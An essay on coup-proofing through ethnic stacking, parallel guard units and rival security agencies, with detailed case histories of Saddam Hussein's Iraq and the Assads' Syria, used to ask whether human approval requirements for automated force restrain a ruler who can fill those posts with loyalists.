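# Coup-proofing by ethnic stacking and parallel guard units, and what it implies for who approves automated force

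## What coup-proofing is, and why it bears on human approval of force

Coup-proofing is the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined it this way in *Coup-Proofing* (1999), a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. For years before the study, observers had expected Saddam Hussein's generals to remove him for losing the 1991 Gulf War, but they had not. Rulers who fear their own soldiers have given key commands to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect, built guard forces to face down the regular army, and set several intelligence services to watch the officers and one another.

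Quinlivan took his idea of a coup from Edward Luttwak's *Coup D'Etat*, a practical handbook on how to carry one out. As Luttwak describes it, plotters infiltrate a small but vital part of the state machinery and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They have to be quick, because the remaining officials and the population must accept the new rulers before anyone organises resistance. An assassin may kill the ruler without gaining power. In Hamilton College's *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, a 2020 interview about her book of the same name, the political scientist Erica De Bruin says that scholars generally count only illegal and overt attempts, and that the force behind them usually has to come from the regular military. A coup is therefore an illegal seizure of executive power by people inside the state, usually with part of the armed forces. Quinlivan gives a count of 55 attempted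 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of which succeeded.

### Why a ruler depends on people who could refuse him

A ruler cannot escape this danger by doing without armed men, because he needs them against everyone else. In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) disputed the view that modern weapons had made revolution hopeless. She pointed out that governments had always outgunned their populations by so wide a margin that better weapons hardly changed the odds. Revolutions happened anyway, once soldiers and police would no longer use their weapons. In the Hungarian revolution, the arms passed to the rebels within a few hours.

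Arendt's other example is President de Gaulle's trip to Germany during the French student revolt of 1968 to see General Massu and other commanders. He had the formal authority to give them orders, but Arendt thought he went to ask for their support, and made concessions to get it, because orders would not have been enough. She argued that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture depends on a secret police and its informers.

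Armed forces strong enough to protect the state are also strong enough to threaten it, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) built a formal model of it in *The Guardianship Dilemma* and concluded that the usual logic is flawed. Officers who overthrow a government inherit its enemies, so they have to consider whether they could defeat those enemies after winning the coup. The stronger the enemies, the more reason officers have to stay loyal. A ruler without strong enemies needs other ways to keep officers loyal, and coup-proofing is largely a set of such methods.

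### The five elements

Quinlivan found the same five elements in all three of his countries. The most familiar is the use of special loyalties. A ruler fills the posts from which someone could stage or stop a coup with members of his own family, tribe, sect, religion or ethnic group, a practice known as ethnic stacking. Saddam Hussein also married two of his daughters to key officials. Quinlivan calls a group bound closely enough to the ruler to act together with him a "community of trust". The ruler applies the strict test of loyalty only to the critical posts and lets a much wider range of people into the rest of the regime, partly because a small community cannot supply enough men for a large army.

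Stacking alone leaves the regular army as the only serious force in the country, so rulers also create a parallel military. A parallel guard unit is an armed force outside the regular military's chain of command, kept to protect the ruler, including from the army. According to Quinlivan, it can be smaller than the army and need not be able to win a civil war, but it must be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight disloyal troops around the palace, the ministries and the other points that plotters must take. He adds that it should report to the ruler by some route other than the defence ministry, and that it should have the same equipment as regular units, so that officers planning a coup have to reckon with it. Its members must also believe they could face the army. In Saudi Arabia, for example, garrisons of the National Guard stand between the capital and the regular forces.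 A ruler who trusts his guard can keep a bigger regular army and send it abroad with less worry about what it might do at home.

Counterbalancing is the broader strategy of dividing armed power among rival forces so that each can resist a coup by another. De Bruin includes presidential guards, militarised police and militias among the suitable forces, provided that they answer to the regime independently of the military and can reach the places a coup would target. Quinlivan, who was more demanding, noted an earlier prediction that paramilitary police might balance armies, but wrote that this had not happened where the army had heavy weapons.

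The other elements of coup-proofing get less attention. Rulers set up several internal security agencies with overlapping jurisdictions, each reporting directly to the ruler, and have them watch the military and each other. In Syria, air force intelligence and military intelligence both handled domestic security and foreign operations. Quinlivan compared this to a market with many sellers of security and one demanding buyer. If one agency misses a plot or joins it, a competitor has good reason to tell the ruler.

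These rulers also build technical expertise in the regular army, even though they fear its officers. Quinlivan argues that this helps protect the ruler because of how trained officers plan. A staff college, which all three countries had, teaches officers to estimate how much force an operation requires. An officer considering a coup assumes the worst case, in which the plotters must defeat the guard in battle, and concludes that they need several times its strength. They must then recruit more units, which adds conspirators and messages and makes it more likely that an informer hears of the plot. Meanwhile the regime tries to weaken the officers' loyalty to one another, to keep them from uniting as they gain skill. The argument is ingenious, but it rests on reasoning about how planners think, not on evidence from abandoned plots.

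All of this costs money, and Quinlivan counted funding as a separate element. Iraq and Saudi Arabia had oil revenue. Syria had far less cash and found other rewards. Security officials there took the profits from goods smuggled in from Lebanon, which gave them a strong interest in keeping their posts.

Quinlivan credited both the contents and the terminology of the list to Donald Horowitz, whose *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985) has a section on preventing coups in ethnically divided states. Horowitz had noticed that his recommendations resembled the principles colonial powers followed when recruiting local troops. The French in Syria drew officers from Alawites, Druze, Isma'ilis, Christians and Kurds, and took very few from the Sunni majority. The British in Iraq raised a ground force from the Assyrian Christian minority. A foreign power could expect such troops to have little in common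 with the population they policed. The arrangement could be terrible for the minority. After Iraq became independent, the Assyrians suffered a massacre in the summer of 1933.

The word "proof" overstates what these methods achieve. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* uses data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013. It finds that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of coups and gives rulers more time, but the underlying risk of a coup stays high, even for those who last for decades.

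### A force that attacks, and a force that will not act

Coup-proofing by definition targets the danger that an armed force will attack the ruler. A force can also endanger the ruler by staying in its barracks or holding its fire while somebody else seeks to overthrow the regime. Quinlivan tied these two dangers to different institutions. He argued that the regular army threatens a regime when it moves against it, not when it is passive, whereas a regime can fall merely because its security services stop doing their jobs. He cited Trotsky, who saw the desertion of the police in the Russian capital in 1917 as a sign that the insurrection was about to succeed.

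Soldiers and officials defect when they refuse orders, desert or change sides. Neu (2021), writing for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, included even soldiers who follow orders inefficiently, along with those who disobey outright, demand that the dictator step down or join the opposition.

The distinction matters because a method that protects against an attack may do nothing about a refusal, or may make one more likely. Neu compared two strategies. In the first, a ruler who came to power with the army's help later builds a civilian party and pushes the officers aside. When mass protests come, those officers still have the means and a motive to seize power, as in Mali in 1991. In the second, a ruler takes personal control of the security forces, promotes for loyalty and favours his guard with arms and money. Dividing the military and keeping it under watch makes a coup harder,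 but the officers he has passed over have good reason to abandon him. In Benin in 1990, the military abandoned President Kérékou and backed a national conference that set out to strip him of power. Neu found support for this pattern in a statistical analysis of civil resistance campaigns against authoritarian governments from 1950 to 2011. Because the sample consists of rulers who already faced mass protests, it is better evidence about behaviour in a crisis than about quiet years.

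Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, went further and argued that refusal is the main reason dictators fear a capable army. Competent militaries often survive a change of regime intact. Their officers can expect to keep their careers under the next government, so they have little motive to fight for the current one, even if they would never stage a coup. In Paine's account, such an army becomes dependable only when the opposition movement is so radical that it threatens the whole elite. This is in tension with Quinlivan's case for expertness, because training may deter an officer from plotting while also making him someone the next ruler will want to employ.

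Of Quinlivan's five elements, the guard force and the rival agencies protect the ruler mainly against attack. Tanks beside the palace can stop other tanks, but they cannot make a conscript fire into a crowd. Special loyalties and money are more likely to help against both attack and refusal to fire, because a man who expects to lose everything if the ruler falls has a reason to act for him as well as a reason not to turn on him.

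### When machines replace the soldiers

Arendt allowed one exception to her rule that every ruler needs supporters. Robot soldiers, she wrote, could remove the human factor and conceivably let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She made the point in passing in 1969, but writers have since treated it as a practical concern. The international relations scholar Heather Roff, in Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), argued that authoritarian rulers would want autonomous weapons mostly for use at home. A ruler who represses through people has to keep those people content with pay, status and favours. With machines, he would need neither to provide these rewards nor to fear dissatisfaction.

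Automated force means weapons or police machines that can act without a human operating each one. It appeals to rulers as protection against both coups and uprisings. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that uncrewed nuclear delivery systems might especially attract a regime that fears a coup by its own military elite. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds an army and police force of drones and robots designed for total loyalty and uses them to suppress uprisings. It also warns that insiders or hackers could take over such a force, which would make coups more likely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that security forces have kept governments in touch with the people they govern because whole organisations and individual officers can refuse certain orders, and that automation weakens this check.

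Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), conceded that people must still build, program and maintain drones. He did not find this very reassuring, because a programmer or an electrician can justify doing his job far more easily than someone who has to arrest or kill dissenters. A reader who commented on Roff's essay imagined an intermediate stage in which riot-control robots might still need remote human supervision, but the supervisors could be few, unarmed and housed in a few buildings. Digital records would show what each of them did, and a small number of armed loyalists could manage all the supervisors.

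Keeping a human in charge is also a legal and political demand. A 2025 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons cites the UN Human Rights Committee's statement that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly without meaningful human intervention. Two UN special rapporteurs have written that officers policing an assembly must stay personally in control of the release of force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that states might insist on human control of their adversaries' weapons as well as their own, because even an adversary's officers may show compassion that a machine lacks. It also asks whether military AI systems can permit human disobedience at all.

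Suppose a state requires the consent of one or more officials before automated force may be used, and these officials can refuse. Their posts may be called approval seats. The holder of a seat commands no troops and may have no means of attacking anyone, but he can block the use of automated force by withholding consent, where blocking force once took a regiment refusing to march. A ruler who has studied coup-proofing will see that he can pack the seats, meaning fill them with people chosen because they will not refuse him. Packing is ethnic stacking applied to far fewer posts, although the ruler could also choose party loyalists or people with a great deal to lose. On its face, a rule that requires a human decision does not stop him from appointing a relative to make it.

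If machines replace soldiers and a few humans must still consent to the use of force, their consent would probably still mean something even if they were chosen for loyalty. A loyal approver can still stop a machine that has picked the wrong target or reject an order that a plotter has forged, and the ruler would want him to. It is less clear that he would refuse an order that really came from the ruler, such as one to fire on a crowd, and his consent restrains the ruler only if there is some order he would refuse. No state is known to have run an automated army with approvers chosen for loyalty, so any conclusion has to be inferred from how human guards and commanders chosen for loyalty responded to their rulers' orders.

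## Iraq under Saddam Hussein: kin, tribes and guards within guards

Saddam Hussein was president of Iraq from 1979 until an American-led invasion overthrew him in 2003. His own officers never managed to remove him. The invaders captured the regime's files and questioned its generals, so there is an unusually detailed record of how a ruler who feared his army decided who could use force and when.

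### From the party to Tikrit

Saddam's party, the Baath, was a secular Arab nationalist movement that took power in 1963 but soon lost it to the army. It regained power in a coup on 17 July 1968 and secured its control with another on 30 July. Determined not to let the army overthrow them again, its leaders purged officers they suspected and replaced them with party members, whom they quickly made regular officers. They also built up a party militia, the Popular Army, as a mass alternative to the regular forces. According to Quinlivan, it may have reached 650,000 members during the war with Iran, but it had little training and few supporting weapons, and its units often collapsed when the Iranians attacked.

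The leaders put more trust in relatives and neighbours. Iraqi Baathists had depended on family and tribal contacts while the party was underground, and they continued to do so in office. Three of the five members of the first Revolutionary Command Council, the new ruling body, came from Tikrit, a town on the Tigris north of Baghdad, and two of the three were related. Saddam and the new president, Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr, both belonged to the Beijat clan of the al-Bu Nasir tribe. This embarrassed the leadership enough that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe, clan or home town. Two years later the historian Hanna Batatu, whom Quinlivan quotes, described the Tikritis as ruling through the party.

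The ban hid these ties from the public, but Saddam had access to party dossiers that recorded every member's tribal associations. He used them to put trusted associates in key positions and to move men whose loyalty he doubted to the edge of the power structure. MERIP's *Shaykhs and Ideologues* (2000) describes three bodies that handled recruitment. Beijats or their close allies always ran the party's military bureau, Saddam personally headed the Bureau of Public Relations, which controlled all the security services, and a Committee of Tribes policed the Syrian border. Through these bodies he could buy the support of poor clans across the Sunni areas. His own clan had preference in the Republican Guard, the Defence Ministry, the Baghdad garrison and the air force, where officers could most easily attack or defend the palace.

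By the time Saddam took the presidency from al-Bakr in July 1979, the two men shared power with very few others. MERIP's *Not Quite Armageddon* (1984) puts the core of the Revolutionary Command Council at about half a dozen men, who held the main security posts. Everyone else behind the 1968 coup had lost his position or worse. As president, Saddam stopped hiding family's role in his appointments.

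### The Kzar plot

In June 1973 the regime came close to falling to Nazim Kzar. He was its only security chief, so no rival was in a position to watch him. He organised his coup attempt badly and had little political support, but Quinlivan judges that his monopoly on security very nearly made up for both.

After Kzar, the regime multiplied its security agencies, gave them overlapping work and kept reshuffling them. The Military Security Service was entirely independent of the others and had about 5,000 people, enough to place agents in every military formation at every level. Saddam added the Special Security Organization shortly after he became president. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that this organization had more than 5,500 people and that its purpose was to find threats to Saddam and his position. The group also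 reported that, by the end, four intelligence agencies and each of the guard forces answered directly to him.

Some evidence suggests that this worked on the agencies themselves. The Washington Institute's *Building toward Crisis* (1998), a summary of a talk by the historian Amatzia Baram, reports defections and attempted coups in the army in the 1990s and poor morale even in the Republican Guard, but found no significant dissent in the Special Security Organization.

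### A guard that outgrew the inner circle

The Republican Guard was a small formation in the capital before 1968. Saddam used his position in the party to fill it with Baathists from the regular army and then, increasingly, with men from Tikrit. Its job was to stop a coup in Baghdad, which did not require many men. When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, the Guard was one mechanised infantry brigade, somewhat over normal strength, and Saddam kept it out of the invasion.

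Saddam held the Guard brigade back for only a few weeks. Iraqi troops reached the Iranian city of Khorramshahr within days but could not drive out the infantry defending it. The regime hurriedly trained the Guard brigade and a special forces brigade in street fighting and sent them in. Iraq took the city on 24 October. Even then, the regime sent one unit back to Baghdad to protect the leadership.

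By 1986 the Guard had about seven brigades. On 15 March 1987 Saddam met his commanders and senior officials, reportedly to discuss whether Iraq's defensive strategy of wearing the Iranians down might lose the war. They decided to step up attacks on tankers and the use of gas, and to expand the Guard into a force that could mount an offensive. The Guard grew to twenty-eight brigades under six roughly division-sized commands.

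Saddam's tribe, with about one Iraqi in a thousand, was too small to fill such a force, and so was Tikrit. The regime began taking men from many communities, so it had to screen them in other ways and offer a wider range of rewards. It transferred competent officers from the army and drafted college students. Baathist doctrine treated tribalism as a remnant of colonialism, and the party had set out to weaken the sheikhs, but by 1982 the regime was specially recruiting from the Jubbur tribe for the Guard. Saddam reversed this doctrine to the point of once calling the Baath Party itself a tribe. *The Iraqi Tribes and the Post-Saddam System* (Baram 2003) reports that over the years the sheikhs received money, weapons, land and authority over their tribesmen, and that the government ignored their smuggling. Young men from friendly tribes could expect quick promotion.

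The larger Guard fought well in the offensives that ended the war with Iran, and in August 1990 it led the invasion of Kuwait. General Nizar al-Khazraji, then the army's chief of staff, later said the Guard had invaded without his knowledge. The Guard no longer needed the army's help to attack a neighbour, and presumably would not have needed it to attack Baghdad either. Saddam, who had built the Guard to protect himself from the army, therefore needed protection from the Guard as well.

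The Special Republican Guard was an inner layer meant to protect the leadership from every other force, including the ordinary Republican Guard. After the Gulf War, the regime built it from battalions of the surviving Guard divisions, reshuffling the men for reliability. Quinlivan dates the unit to this period, but the Iraq Survey Group refers to a Special Republican Guard by 1987, so Saddam may have enlarged an existing unit. By 1998 it had four brigades, while the ordinary Guard had six divisions. Baram reports that Saddam recruited large numbers of young, uneducated men into the forces closest to him, first from Tikrit and al-Ujah, the village where he grew up, and then from other Sunni districts and even some Shiite ones.

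The fear of the Republican Guard was reasonable. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), the fullest account of the regime's last years, reports several failed coup attempts in the 1990s, at least one of them by members of the Guard. It is a US military study based on captured documents and interviews with dozens of senior Iraqis.

### Complicity as a bond

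Kinship and money gave men a reason to want Saddam to stay in power. Members of the security services also had reason to fear his fall because of what they had done for him. The agencies offered fast promotion, high pay and privileges, which attracted ambitious and ruthless people who might otherwise have sold their services to the next ruler. Quinlivan argues that once these people had tortured and killed, they could not simply change sides after a coup. He cites a journalist's report that Kurdish rebels captured a prison defended by some 300 secret policemen and guards, none of whom survived.

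The uprisings of March 1991 were the hardest test of this bond. Soldiers of the regular army, just defeated in Kuwait, rebelled near Basra. Much of the Shiite population of the south joined them, while the Kurds revolted in the north. Rebels killed security men who had surrendered and attacked the families of officials. Quinlivan thinks this violence may have rallied people who could not escape their association with the regime, and perhaps some who had doubts about it. In Baghdad, the police and the security units remained at their posts, and the city stayed quiet. Fear of revenge was only part of the reason, since many residents owed their jobs to the government, which also controlled the food supply and had at least two Republican Guard brigades in the area.

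Saddam seems to have used the same bond at the top of the state. Days after becoming president, he had an official tell a meeting of senior Baathists that there was a plot against the party. Saddam smoked a cigar as his men named 66 of those involved and led them out of the hall. According to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, he had all of them executed, and one source claimed that the men who replaced them supplied the firing squads. Tariq Aziz, who served Saddam for decades, later as foreign minister, called it the cruellest thing he knew Saddam to have done.

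A ruler can use complicity to bind men who are not his kin, but it holds them only as long as they expect the next government to punish them. Quinlivan therefore thought that anyone trying to bring down such a regime would weaken its support more by offering its supporters survival than by threatening them with destruction. Complicity could presumably also bind an official who must approve the use of automated force. If he has consented to one massacre, he has reason to fear a change of government, and so has reason to consent to another.

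Saddam concluded from the 1991 revolts that the army and, to a lesser extent, the Republican Guard had been too slow and not ruthless enough against the rebels. In October 1994 he created the Fedayeen Saddam, a militia for crushing revolts, in which his elder son Uday took a close interest. Its 1998 regulations required the execution of a section commander if his section was defeated, a platoon commander if two of his sections were defeated, and so on up to the commander of an area. Any fighter who hesitated in his duties was also to be executed.

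### Plots and feuds among the trusted

The Jubbur had been among the tribes the regime most wanted for the Guard. In January 1990, less than a decade after the special recruiting began, members of the tribe tried to assassinate Saddam. Baram writes that many retirements, arrests and executions followed. In the early 1990s the regime turned on prominent members of the Ubayd, another favoured tribe, treating them as would-be revolutionaries. In December 1994 Wafiq al-Samarrai, a Sunni major general from the town of Samarra, appeared in Iraqi Kurdistan and declared his support for the opposition. According to Baram's *An Iraqi General Defects* (1995), he was the most senior army general to defect since the Kuwait war.

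The Dulaym, a large Sunni federation west of Baghdad, worked closely with the regime until it executed one of their best-known men, the air force general Mazlum al-Dulaymi. His kinsmen in the town of Ramadi protested, and the Fedayeen brutally suppressed the protest, which Baram dates to August 1995. When a ruler recruits by tribe, he cannot easily punish one officer without offending the officer's relatives, many of whom he has also armed. In 1986 Saddam tortured and executed Umar al-Haza, a major general from his own tribe, for slandering his mother. Some sources say the general's son later supplied the information that let gunmen badly wound Uday in December 1996.

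Saddam's closest relatives gave him as much trouble as the tribes did. Adnan Khayr Allah, his cousin, brother-in-law and oldest friend, was minister of defence when he died in a helicopter crash in 1989, and Saddam's maternal relatives suspected Saddam of arranging it. In 1995 Saddam sacked two half-brothers and a cousin from top posts, including those of defence minister and head of General Security. According to the Middle East Forum's *Turmoil in Iraq*, Uday reportedly shot his uncle Watban after a party on 7 August that year. That month, the brothers Husayn Kamil and Saddam Kamil, who had married Saddam's daughters, fled to Jordan.

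Husayn Kamil had headed the Special Security Organization from as early as 1983 until 1989, and by 1987 he also oversaw the Republican Guard and the arms industry, according to the Iraq Survey Group. He left even though the regime had given him money, power and a marriage into Saddam's family. The brothers returned in February 1996 after Saddam promised them an amnesty, and gunmen killed them along with their father and sister.

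None of this brought Saddam down, partly because of how he had spread the tribes across the security forces. The Washington Institute observed that no tribe controlled enough of any security branch to threaten him, and that tribesmen outside the forces had too few weapons for a revolt. He no longer trusted the Jubbur, the Ubayd or the Dulaym but still needed them, so he removed members of the suspect clans from the most sensitive posts, watched them closely and kept employing them elsewhere. A successful attack on the Kurdish city of Irbil in August and September 1996 also helped by restoring morale in the Republican Guard.

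Baram wrote in July 2003 to tell the occupation authorities which tribes might work with them, so he was looking for grievances. But he also noted that many Jubburis and Ubaydis were still serving at the end, and he concluded that individuals often put a promising career ahead of an injury to their tribe. Tribal membership was therefore a poor guide to what a particular officer would do, which may be why Saddam had so many people watching the officers he had chosen.

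### Who could move a brigade in 2003

By the time of the American invasion, Iraqi commanders needed permission for almost everything. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis found that even in peacetime, moving a minor unit required a long and redundant approval process that often ended with Saddam. A Republican Guard division commander could move only small elements on his own authority, but to move a brigade he had to apply through his corps commander to the Guard's staff in Baghdad. War made the procedure more centralised. General Raad Hamdani, who commanded the Guard's II Corps south of the capital, was still asking permission to move brigades on 2 and 3 April, as American forces closed in on Baghdad.

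Iraq strictly required human approval before anyone used the army. This requirement restrained the officers but not Saddam, because he was the one who gave approval.

He also controlled where each force could go. The regular army, which he trusted least, held the outer defensive ring, and the Republican Guard stood closer to the centre. Only the Special Republican Guard could enter Baghdad, and Saddam would not let the army have maps of the city. American planners worried that he would use the Republican Guard to turn Baghdad into another Stalingrad, but he feared a coup too much to let it into the city. The Special Republican Guard could not coordinate with other forces. Its commander recalled that no other unit could come near his and that officers of the different forces were not allowed to visit one another.

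A senior commander had at least five security organisations watching him. Hamdani made sure to invite all the spies to his staff meetings, including those he was not supposed to know about, because anyone left out might report the meeting to Baghdad as a secret gathering. Another officer said a colleague had spent six months in jail for a joke about the Guard's security office. Commanders of neighbouring units did not dare compare plans, and the head of the Guard's I Corps had to send out reconnaissance patrols to learn where the Iraqi units on his flanks were.

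Kinship could exempt a man from some of these restrictions. The commander of the Al-Nida Division, which covered the eastern approaches to Baghdad, trained his men much as he liked, moved one of his brigades' garrisons and spoke directly to other division commanders during the war. He told an interviewer that he could do this because he was a Tikriti and the others were not. By contrast, staff officers told the commander of the Baghdad Division, which was at Kut, well southeast of the capital, exactly where to place even his smallest units, though they had never visited the area.

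The command of the Special Republican Guard shows the loyalty-competence trade-off at its most extreme: a ruler who picks people for loyalty gets less able ones. Saddam gave the post to Major General Barzan Abd al-Ghafur. A fellow general explained that Barzan was Saddam's cousin, was not intelligent enough to threaten the regime and was not brave enough to join anyone else's plot. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, which draws on similar interviews, lists the qualifications for the job as nepotism, stupidity and cowardice. Barzan had not wanted the job, which he called the most dangerous in the regime.

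A coward who cannot lead troops can still approve automated force, so a ruler who gave that job to men like Barzan might suffer less for it than Saddam did. This is an inference, and it does not apply when the ruler needs the approver to notice a mistake.

Saddam's younger son Qusay supervised the Republican Guard from 2001, although his only military experience was a short stay at the Iranian front in 1984. On 18 December 2002 he and the Guard's chief of staff presented its commanders with a new plan for defending Baghdad. Troops would fall back through a series of rings around the city on Saddam's order and fight to the death in the last one. The plan took no account of rivers or bridges, or of how whole divisions could retreat at the same time under air attack. When several officers objected, Qusay answered that his father had already signed it.

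The harm became clear in the first days of April. Hamdani had wanted to destroy the Al-Qaid bridge over the Euphrates, on the road to Baghdad, since 23 March, but Saddam had forbidden it. Hamdani had his men fit explosives anyway and ordered a trusted colonel, in person and in writing, to blow up the bridge when American forces approached, without waiting for further instructions. Hamdani's chief of staff then inspected the work and told the colonel to ignore the order because it contravened Saddam's. He warned that security men would kill Hamdani if the bridge was destroyed. Hamdani later said that both officers had acted out of loyalty to him.

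On 2 April Saddam's son Qusay called an emergency meeting. The defence minister brought word from Saddam that the American advance from the south was a trick and that the real attack would come from Jordan, in the west. Saddam wanted the Al-Nida Division moved to the northwest of the city. Hamdani objected that the main attack was coming through Karbala, to the southwest. Qusay wavered and asked the others what they thought. The minister said he could not tell whether Hamdani was right, but they should carry out Saddam's orders. The army's chief of staff said everyone must be "100 percent with Saddam". Qusay sent the division northwest but finally let Hamdani destroy the bridge. Moments later, an officer telephoned to report American armour moving towards the bridge.

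The explosives damaged only one of the bridge's two spans. That night Hamdani tried to retake the bridge with troops who had never practised moving in the dark or manoeuvring as a division. American aircraft killed most of the division's staff on the road. At 6.30 the next morning he reported that the attack had failed, and about four hours later local civilians told him that 150 American tanks were heading for Baghdad.

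Most of this account comes from Hamdani, who had an obvious interest in blaming others for the defeat. A captured memorandum to Saddam, dated 2 April, supports him on one important point. It passed on a Russian intelligence report that the heaviest American concentration was near Karbala. On the effect of the restrictions, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis judged that Hamdani's proposed defence, which would have used the cities to offset American technology, would probably have caused many more American casualties without changing the result.

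The regime fell in less than three weeks. A RAND study (2007) examined why the regular army and the Republican Guard had fought so little. By the end, most of the army had gone home. Barzan, whose men were supposed to make the last stand, spent most of the war in hiding. The Fedayeen did fight, attacking armoured columns and dying by the thousand. Quinlivan did not count a passive army as a threat to a regime, but it became one when an invader was advancing on Baghdad.

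## Syria under the Assads: a sectarian officer corps from 1970 to the collapse of 2024

Hafez al-Assad, an air force officer, seized power in Syria in November 1970. Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups there between 1949 and 1970. No later coup succeeded against Hafez or his son Bashar, who inherited the presidency in 2000 and lost it to a rebel army in December 2024. The Assads were Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 per cent of the population, whom many Sunni Muslims regard as heretics. Saddam's tribe was too small to fill his guard, but the Alawites had enough men for several guard forces and most of the important commands. Syria is therefore a better test of how far a ruler can rely on a whole sect.

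### How Alawite officers came to control the army

The usual explanation for the sectarian officer corps begins with the French, who ruled Syria between the world wars and recruited heavily from minorities, though more so for the ranks than for the officers. Batatu's *Some Observations on the Social Roots of Syria's Ruling Military Group* describes eight infantry battalions in the Troupes Spéciales, the local force under French command. Three were entirely or largely Alawite, and none was Sunni Arab. According to Al Majalla's *The history of Syria's army*, the last French census put Sunnis at only 30.7 per cent of the force.

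At the military academy, by contrast, Sunni Arabs made up 45.8 per cent of the 279 officers who graduated under the French, and Alawites only 5.7 per cent, according to Bou Nassif's *Turbulent from the Start* (2020). An article in Daraj uses the same group of graduates to argue that the French did not discriminate against Sunnis at all. Bou Nassif's figures are hard to reconcile with Quinlivan's description of an officer corps with very few Sunnis.

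Batatu also doubted that French recruiting could explain an army that grew up after the French had left. Syria inherited about 7,000 men in 1946, but the landowners and merchants then in government thought this too expensive and had cut the force to 2,500 by 1948. By the mid-1960s it had more than 60,000. Batatu attributed the Alawite share of the ranks mainly to poverty. Alawite peasants in the plains often kept only a quarter of what they grew, and many joined the army to escape. In the 1950s and 1960s a conscript could buy his way out of service for 500 or 600 Syrian pounds. Most Sunnis in the cities could find the money, but an Alawite peasant had to work several seasons to earn it. In 1955 the head of military intelligence was surprised to find that nearly two-thirds of the non-commissioned officers were Alawites.

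Alawites reached the top of the officer corps through a series of purges, but sectarian favouritism predated their rise. Bou Nassif argues that the strongmen who ruled at intervals from 1949 to 1963 distrusted minority officers and relied mainly on fellow Sunnis. In March 1963 the Syrian Baath Party took power in a coup. A secret committee of Baathist officers, formed in Cairo in 1959 with Alawites at its core, played a leading part. Its members later controlled the party's military section, which let them decide who entered the academies and who commanded each unit.

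Sunni officers were more numerous but could not act together because they were divided by region, class and party. One group of Sunnis repeatedly helped to purge another. Alawite officers and their allies broke a Druze faction in September 1966 and the last bloc of rural Sunnis in February 1968. Quinlivan dates the end of Isma'ili influence to the suicide of a prominent officer in 1969. That left two Alawite generals, Salah Jadid and Hafez al-Assad, and Assad removed Jadid in 1970.

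Batatu did not think these men had always acted consciously as Alawites. They were also Baathists, and men from poor villages who resented the cities. But they had deliberately taken control of the units that mattered in a coup, such as the armoured brigades near the capital, the air squadrons and the intelligence services. The Alawites in power also used force against other Alawites, putting down a peasant rising in 1969 over debts to a state bank.

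### The forces around Damascus

Assad gave the largest of his guard forces, the Defense Companies, to his younger brother Rifaat. They protected airfields and government buildings in and around Damascus and controlled the roads into the city. By 1982 they had four brigades, three of them armoured. New Soviet T-72 tanks went first to the guard forces near the capital and then to two trusted armoured divisions, which passed their older tanks on to the units facing Israel. Batatu estimated that the Defense Companies had 12,000 to 25,000 men. Patrick Seale's July 1984 newspaper report, *Assad tries to clean up his regime*, gave more than 30,000 men and about 400 tanks.

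Three other commanders could oppose Rifaat. Adnan Makhlouf, whom Country Studies' *The Power Elite* identifies as the president's brother-in-law, led the Republican Guard, which protected the president. Ali Haydar led the Special Forces, a reserve of up to 8,000 commandos and paratroopers. Shafiq Fayyad led the 3rd Armored Division, which belonged to the regular army but was stationed near the capital and was known as the "anti-coup" division. Some Sunnis held senior posts, including the defence minister, Mustafa Tlass, but Batatu thought they had no power base of their own and got their authority from Assad.

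By the early 1980s these men had good reason to fear losing power. Islamist militants had begun assassinating prominent Alawites in 1976, and in June 1979 they murdered several dozen Alawite and Christian officer cadets in Aleppo. In February 1982 the regime crushed an uprising in the city of Hama with artillery. The CIA's *Syria* (1983) put the number of civilians killed at up to 10,000, and other estimates are far higher. Rifaat's men did much of the killing. Tribe, doctrine and money divided the Alawites, but Batatu believed that dread of what would happen to them all if the regime fell held those of every rank together.

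The CIA agreed that Assad relied on this fear. In an assessment completed in August 1983, three months before Assad had a heart attack, it concluded that his inner circle was loyal, that no rival was in sight and that his disagreements with Rifaat were largely for show. It added that any coup would most likely come from within the Alawite community.

### The confrontation of 1984

Much of what we know about the next six months comes from men who sided with Hafez, and their accounts differ on some dates. The Wikipedia article *1984 Syrian coup attempt*, which draws on books by Seale and Batatu, dates the heart attack to 12 November 1983. From his hospital bed, Hafez appointed a committee of senior officials to run the country and left Rifaat out. Rifaat reportedly declared himself a candidate for president on 13 November.

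*When Hafez al-Assad fell ill, Rifaat acted as a "legitimate heir"* (Hamidi, 2024) contains the recollections of Abdul Halim Khaddam, then foreign minister. Khaddam said Rifaat invited army officers to his office and that most of them pledged to support him as Hafez's successor. Makhlouf and Ali Duba, the head of military intelligence, refused. Khaddam was Rifaat's rival and may have exaggerated. If he was right, most of the officers Rifaat approached were willing to replace Hafez with his brother while Hafez was still alive.

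On the evening Khaddam learned of the committee, a battalion of the Defense Companies drove around Umayyad Square in central Damascus, firing into the air. Khaddam and the chief of staff went to Rifaat's house to calm him. Meanwhile, Duba's service smuggled anti-tank weapons from units outside the capital to the Republican Guard, and the army command moved several divisions to the outskirts. Another witness told Hamidi that thousands of soldiers came secretly from Lebanon in ambulances. For about a week, Rifaat's men pasted his portrait over the president's, and the security services restored the president's portraits.

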